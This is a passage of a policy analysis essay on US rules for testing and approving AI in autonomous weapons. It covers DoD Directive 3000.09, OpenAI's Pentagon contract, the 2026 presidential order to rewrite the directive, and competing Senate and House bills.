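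The sentence on testing has more substance. It cites the directive "dtd 25 January 2023" and requires thorough checks and tests of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before the Pentagon deploys them, to "ensure they perform as intended" under realistic conditions. This closely follows the directive, except that the 2023 version replaced the 2012 version's "ensure" with the weaker "sufficient confidence". OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon had agreed to the stricter wording. The Pentagon could answer that a sentence beginning "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" only describes the directive and adds no further requirement. The published clauses don't mention the senior review.

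OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety software around them, and its engineers with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is a fair practical point, since an enemy could cut the weapon off from a cloud model by jamming the data link. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the software runs, so a cloud model that chose targets for drones over a working link, with nobody approving them, would be part of one.

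These safeguards are also somewhat at odds with the testing sentence. OpenAI can update its classifiers, the programs that check how people use the models, whenever it chooses. If a model were part of a weapon, an update made after testing might change how the weapon behaved.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI says its contract offers better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. OpenAI also opposed the supply-chain label.

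### If the Pentagon changes the directive

In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive, so what the contract's citation of it requires is now a practical question. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its systems must therefore meet the current standards even if the Pentagon later changes them.

The date in the testing sentence supports that reading. Parties to a contract can make an outside document part of their agreement, and they usually give its date to fix the version. The weapons clause has no date and refers only to what "Department policy requires", which most naturally means the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. So if a new directive dropped a testing rule, OpenAI could plausibly still insist on the 2023 tests. But if the Pentagon loosened a rule on human control, the contract's limit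 would probably loosen too.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the citation has a short reach:

- It doesn't stop the Pentagon from changing the directive, and officers would follow the new version for every other weapon.
- It protects only against misuse of OpenAI's models, so a weapon with another company's software would be unaffected.
- Outsiders would probably have no right to enforce it. Congress and the people near a target are not parties to the contract.
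- The remedy OpenAI names is to terminate the contract, which it could do only if it learned of the breach.
- The two parties can amend the text whenever they agree to. They added language on surveillance within days of the announcement.

A company would also have to be willing to lose the customer. After what happened to Anthropic, ending a contract over a testing dispute looks riskier than it did in January.

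### When the software is not the weapon

Most known military uses of these models are outside the directive because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Whether the directive covers a model depends on how it is used, so the same model can be covered in one office but not in another.

| What the model does | Does the directive apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reports about an airfield | No | The model is not part of a weapon |
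| Ranks 40 possible targets, from which an officer picks five for homing missiles | To the missiles, but apparently not to the model | A person selects the targets |
| Writes code for a drone's target recognizer | To the code, but probably not to the model | The code becomes part of the drone |
| Sends targets to armed drones that attack without anyone's approval | Yes | Model and drones together select and engage targets |
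| Picks targets aboard a munition | Yes | The model does the weapon's selecting |

A service might evade some testing of the system in the fourth row by defining the weapon as the drones alone and treating the model as a planning tool that sends them coordinates. The drones would still fall under the rules for autonomous weapons, because no operator selected their targets, but testers might examine how well they reach a coordinate without examining how the model chose it. A sensible reviewer would reject that definition, but the directive would be clearer if it ruled it out.

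The ranking of targets in the second row is the most important case because it resembles what the military reportedly does. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes reports that the Pentagon used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them by importance and evaluate whether attacking them was legal. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Many officers presumably shared the decisions, but at that pace there might be little time to question a recommendation.

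Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If a model had copied such a label into a target list and an officer had approved it, the directive would have required testing the missile, which hit the building its operator chose, but not the model.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that systems of this kind can steer commanders toward the machine's choices, and that the military should assess whether they suit the conditions in which people use them. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which apply beyond weapons, call for testing within well-defined uses but lack the directive's detailed testing rules. A contract allowing any lawful use barely defines the uses, so each office would have to decide how it wanted to use the model and test it for that use.

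### Who decides whether a model is reliable enough

The government's case is partly about authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that after the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". This is a strong argument, because voters can't remove a company's executives and a supplier that could disable a model during an operation would be dangerous. Amodei accepted much of it, writing that the department makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors. He claimed only that a seller may decline to sell for a use it thinks unsafe.

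The government also relies on its procedures, but its public defense of them is less careful. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Assigning responsibility to them does not make the software any less likely to cause a bad strike.

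A better version of the argument relies on the directive's own requirements. A weapon that ran on a language model would have to pass the tests in Section 3 and, unless it fitted an exemption, get senior approval twice. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, found it hard to imagine such a weapon passing the review. If he is right, the directive would for now produce the same result as Anthropic's limit, without a company having to refuse.

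Amodei says the "proper guardrails" for such weapons "don't exist today". The Pentagon's own documents partly support him, because DOT&E's manual leaves out generative AI until methods for testing it mature. Officials could apply every rule in good faith and still not know how the weapon would behave in untested conditions. They could also waive the review. But his statement included no error rate or test result that an outsider could check, and "reliable enough" depends on the task. A model that is very poor at telling soldiers from civilians in a town might be adequate for finding warships in empty sea, and a ban on all fully autonomous weapons would forbid both uses. A limit based on reliability should also loosen as models improve.

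A published reliability threshold would have given both sides a standard to measure Claude against. Without one, Anthropic could rely only on its contract, because suppliers have no part in the senior review. The contract could keep Claude out of a weapon, but it did not limit which models the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and xAI.

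## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the Senate bill to make it law

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, giving the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December 2026 no announcement or news report of a new version had turned up, so the 2023 rules on testing and approval appear to be still in force. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it, because the law requires it to notify the defense committees of a change but not the public.

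Meanwhile the Pentagon has moved quickly to reorganize the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander and sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Vincent's account of the memo doesn't mention the directive.

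Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and its planners intend to talk to Congress by the end of December about powers over buying weapons. Under the directive, the service that wants a weapon usually tests it. If the command bought its own drones, it might test them, judge the results and send them into battle, unless Congress or a new directive gave one of those jobs to someone else.

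### What Trump ordered

The order to rewrite the directive is one sentence of the memorandum. The update must account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities" of AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the general policies the White House set out in the same document. The sentence also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, as the department's own rules already do. It doesn't mention testing, senior review, exemptions or waivers.

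Two of those general policies could support opposing changes to the directive. One calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official could cite against the senior review. The other calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous testing to assure this, which an official could cite in favor of harder tests.

The memorandum's definition of robustness is stricter than anything in the directive's testing section. It defines a robust system as one that maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under the 2023 directive, testers only have to show that a weapon's AI is robust according to its design requirements. If the Pentagon adopted the new definition, testers would also have to try a desert base-defense gun in snow, even if nobody planned to use it there. This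 would directly test for distribution shift. But the definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a gun that did much worse in snow might still pass.

Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without official knowledge and approval. It seems to be a response to the Anthropic dispute, but it could also help testers by letting them know when a supplier's update calls for a new test.

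The deadlines are in an odd order. The Pentagon had 90 days to finish the new directive, its policy on testing AI weapons, but the National Security Agency's director and other officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The yearly review could correct this later. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

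Commentators disagree about the overall direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, rejects the label of deregulation and sees the memorandum's purpose as managing the government's dependence on AI that it didn't build. Both readings fit the text, and which one holds for autonomous weapons depends on what the Pentagon puts in the new directive.

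### Senator Gallego's letter

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions in all and requested answers by 26 June.

Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether from weapons or from targets recommended by AI. The question goes beyond the 2023 directive, which apparently doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. He also asked what protections existed for civilians in countries that host US forces, whether those countries had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

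The letter's most original argument is that if an American weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy would have a reason to cause such an accident. For example, an enemy might lure the radar-hunting munition by placing a decoy transmitter next to the host country's barracks. Testers with less time would probably be tempted to drop tests against such tricks, because these tests require a skilled opposing team and are hard to schedule.

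Gallego told NOTUS in mid-June, before the deadline, that Hegseth's office hadn't replied. No public answer had turned up by early December. A defense official gave NOTUS a statement about the directive that addressed human control and legal responsibility but not friendly fire or the time available for testing.

### What the Senate committee put in its bill

On 10 June, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. Most of the language follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft also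 includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It is the committee's first attempt to regulate this field, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's provision as writing the 2023 policy into law. This fairly describes the senior review, but other parts of the committee's text go further than the directive.

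| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Department rule | Required by law |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" for commanders and operators |
| Supervision | Not required for every autonomous weapon | Systems must allow for human supervision |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon stops or asks for input if it can't keep to its limits | People can intervene or end the attack, with fail-safes for manual control |
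| Records | Technology that personnel can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Monitoring by the service that owns the weapon | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |

The committee would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. At the same time, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

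The testing criteria are close to the directive's. DOT&E, the independent testing office, would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and that they are robust enough to minimize failures. If this duty applied to every autonomous weapon, it would extend the office's work to cheap drones that it doesn't now oversee. The Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress would also have to fund the extra work.

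The supervision requirement could change a great deal or very little, depending on its wording. Read literally, it would rule out a munition that hunts radars after losing its data link, because nobody could supervise it or call off the attack. Kelly's bill, as the U.S. Congress published it, is much looser, requiring supervision and a means of stopping the attack "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The munition's designers could argue that supervision wasn't appropriate for a weapon meant to work under jamming. If the final law kept those phrases, it would mainly affect weapons that have a working data link.

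Records of target selection would be useful, but engineers can't read a neural network's "logic" the way they could read Patriot's missile criteria. If a program stored the picture, the version of the network and the score it gave, investigators could rerun the same picture and confirm the mistake, but they still might not learn why the network made it. A munition would also have to transmit its record before it exploded, and jamming could prevent that.

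The repository may be the committee's best idea for weapons that use machine learning. In the earlier example of the armored-vehicle munition, one unit needed 59 uses before it was likely to notice that errors had risen with the season. Ten units that shared their reports would need only about six uses each. Near misses add more information, because a bad attack that an operator stops reveals the same fault as one that goes ahead. But the repository works only if troops report near misses without fear of blame, and if the reports reach testers and the other units that use the weapon.

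Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would address the lack of any published reliability figure by making DOT&E post testing standards on a public website, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines work together. The Arms Control Association doesn't list this among the provisions the committee adopted. According to NOTUS, the committee's bill requires the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. That would help the defense committees, but outsiders still couldn't compare a weapon's results with a standard.

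### The House text and the state of the final bill

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its draft would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The update would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force.

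Those procedures could settle which commander is accountable for targets that a swarm picks by itself, a question the 2023 directive leaves unclear. They wouldn't make the swarm better at picking targets. The Senate committee's text is much more detailed about how weapons should work and how the Pentagon should test them.

Three House members proposed stricter rules in a separate bill on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", having a person watch without approving each shot would probably satisfy the requirement. The bill exempts missile defense, so it wouldn't have covered Patriot in 2003.

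For its first five years, the same bill would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. This is a sensible safeguard against a model's own mistakes, such as confusing a bus with a tank. It would work less well against bad data, like the outdated label reportedly behind the strike on the Iranian school, because an officer who checked the same database would find the same label. Catching that kind of error would require a more current source, such as a recent photograph.

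The defense bill has faced several disputes this year that were not about autonomous weapons. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also decided to attach its bill to the SAVE America Act, a contested measure that would tighten voter ID rules and that Senate leaders said they didn't have the votes to pass.

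POGO (2026) reported on 18 September that the Senate's attempt to bring its bill to the floor had failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against. Negotiators from the two chambers were about to start work on a common text, and the Senate could negotiate from the committee's version. As of early December, no report of a final bill had turned up. If the two chambers don't pass a common text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse.

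The negotiators could adopt the Senate committee's rules, keep only the House's order to update the directive, or write a short law that leaves most details to that update. They also have to decide what happens to the waiver for urgent military need, which the Senate text doesn't directly address, according to Basumallik and colleagues. An official can't normally waive a legal requirement unless Congress allows it, so the omission might end the waiver. The Pentagon could argue that Congress was writing the existing process into law, waiver included, and that a 2025 law requiring notice of waivers shows that Congress accepts them. It would be better to add a sentence about the waiver to the final bill than to leave lawyers to argue about it during an emergency.

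### Which software counts as part of the weapon

Testing and approval rules only help if they cover the right weapons. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means as the Pentagon adds AI to more of its weapons. Its proposal would keep the basic distinction and have officials settle the cases that distinction leaves open.

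The swarm sent after a tank formation is such a case. A revised glossary could say that an operator has selected a "specific target group" only while its members stay together, or only within a stated distance and time of the last sighting. Under either rule, a program office would know whether it needs senior review before it spends money on the swarm. A limit of two kilometers and 30 minutes would be arbitrary, but testers could check it and engineers could build it into the software.

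CSIS favors a larger change, treating the whole software chain as the weapon. Suppose one program finds vehicles in drone video, another labels them and a third ranks them for an officer, who picks five for a homing missile. The 2023 directive requires testing of the missile, but apparently not of the three programs. Under the CSIS approach, testers would follow a vehicle from the first video frame to the explosion.

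Small error rates in each program add up, which is a reason to test the chain as a whole. If each of the three programs is right 98 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain is right only about 94 percent of the time (0.98³). Each program could pass a test with a 98 percent threshold while about one recommendation in 17 was wrong. Mistakes may also build on each other in ways testers can't find by looking at one program at a time. For instance, an officer who sees a high-confidence label may look less closely at the video.

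The main objection is that the chain has no obvious end. The officer also relies on maps, weather forecasts and intelligence reports, some of which come from software. If every such program counted as part of the weapon, a new weather model might require tests of the missile. The senior officials would also have to review a lot of office software, which would leave them less time for the radar hunter.

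The Coons–Reed bill suggests a way to limit this. Its review section covers both autonomous weapons and "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Secretary would have to sort them by how much human judgment they need to limit the risk to US personnel and civilians. Software that labels vehicles as targets would then need much closer attention than a weather model.

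The two approaches are partly compatible, because the directive uses the same definitions for testing and senior review. A wide definition suits testing, which has to cover every program whose mistake could send a missile to the wrong place. Senior review needs a narrower one because it takes up the time of very busy officials. A new version could require testing for the whole chain, but senior review only if the chain can attack without anyone choosing the target.

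### The cases for speed and for caution

Supporters of a faster process point to what US competitors are doing. Trump wrote in the June memorandum that competitors were using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and that previous US administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy". Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date within six months and that the discussion had to include what adversaries were doing.

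There is also a safety argument for speed. If an enemy repaints its vehicles and the munition's network starts to make more mistakes, troops would have to use the worse version or go without the munition until a corrected network is tested.

Gallego argues for caution on practical grounds, as in the letter to Hegseth, and on moral ones. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Better testing would not address this concern, since a perfectly accurate weapon might make war even easier.

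Much of the disagreement is about which part of the process gets shorter. Suppose testers of the armored-vehicle munition can run 20 trials a day with civilian vehicles. In 60 days they complete 1,200. If the network makes no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.25 percent in those conditions. If the Pentagon allows only 15 days, they complete 300 trials, and even with no mistakes the bound rises to 1 percent. The network may be just as good, but officials would have to accept a possible error rate four times as high.

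If the same program also spends 100 days waiting for a test range, a contract change and a meeting of the working group, the Pentagon could save most of that time without cutting any trials. More ranges, more testers and earlier planning would help in the same way. This is the best argument for speed, and it would require the Pentagon to spend more on testing.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, is less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

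### A rule the Pentagon can rewrite, or a law

The practical difference between the directive and the Senate's proposal is who has to agree to a change.

| | Directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto |
| When Congress hears of a change | Up to 30 days afterwards | Before the vote |
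| Who can allow exceptions | The Deputy Secretary | Whoever the law names |
| How long a correction takes | Weeks or months | Often a year or more |

A law would have kept the senior review in place however the Pentagon rewrote the directive in response to Trump's order. If Congress also required the tests by law, fielding an untested weapon would no longer count as a lawful use under the "any lawful use" contracts that the Pentagon wants with AI companies, and a company could refuse to take part without breaking its contract.

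But passing a law doesn't guarantee that the Pentagon will follow it. Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and the Pentagon's next budget request cut the office by two-thirds. A family whose relative was killed by a badly tested weapon would probably have no right to sue over the missing tests. In practice Congress would have to enforce the law through hearings and by withholding money, and it would first need to find out that the Pentagon hadn't complied.

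A law could also preserve the directive's mistakes. The rule about operating states made sense for software with a written list of states, but it gives little guidance on a retrained neural network. The Pentagon could fix that rule in a few months, whereas Congress would probably have to wait for the next defense bill. Some of the Senate committee's language would also be outdated and slow to fix if engineers found a better way to record how a weapon chose its target.

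Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law, keep some power to waive it, and have the law expire after one or two years unless lawmakers renew it. Congress would then have to revisit the rules as the technology changed, and the Pentagon would have a regular chance to explain which requirements weren't working.

An expiry date would suit the technical details better than the basic safeguards. Those safeguards include two rounds of senior approval, a tester who doesn't answer to the service that wants the weapon, a stated limit on unintended engagements and prompt notice of waivers. They would make sense for both programmed and learned weapons and aren't likely to become outdated in two years. Methods for testing neural networks might become outdated that quickly, so the Pentagon's manuals are a better place for them. If the whole law expired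 at once, keeping the safeguards would depend on Congress passing a defense bill on time. In 2026, a dispute about a war kept the Senate's version from reaching the floor.
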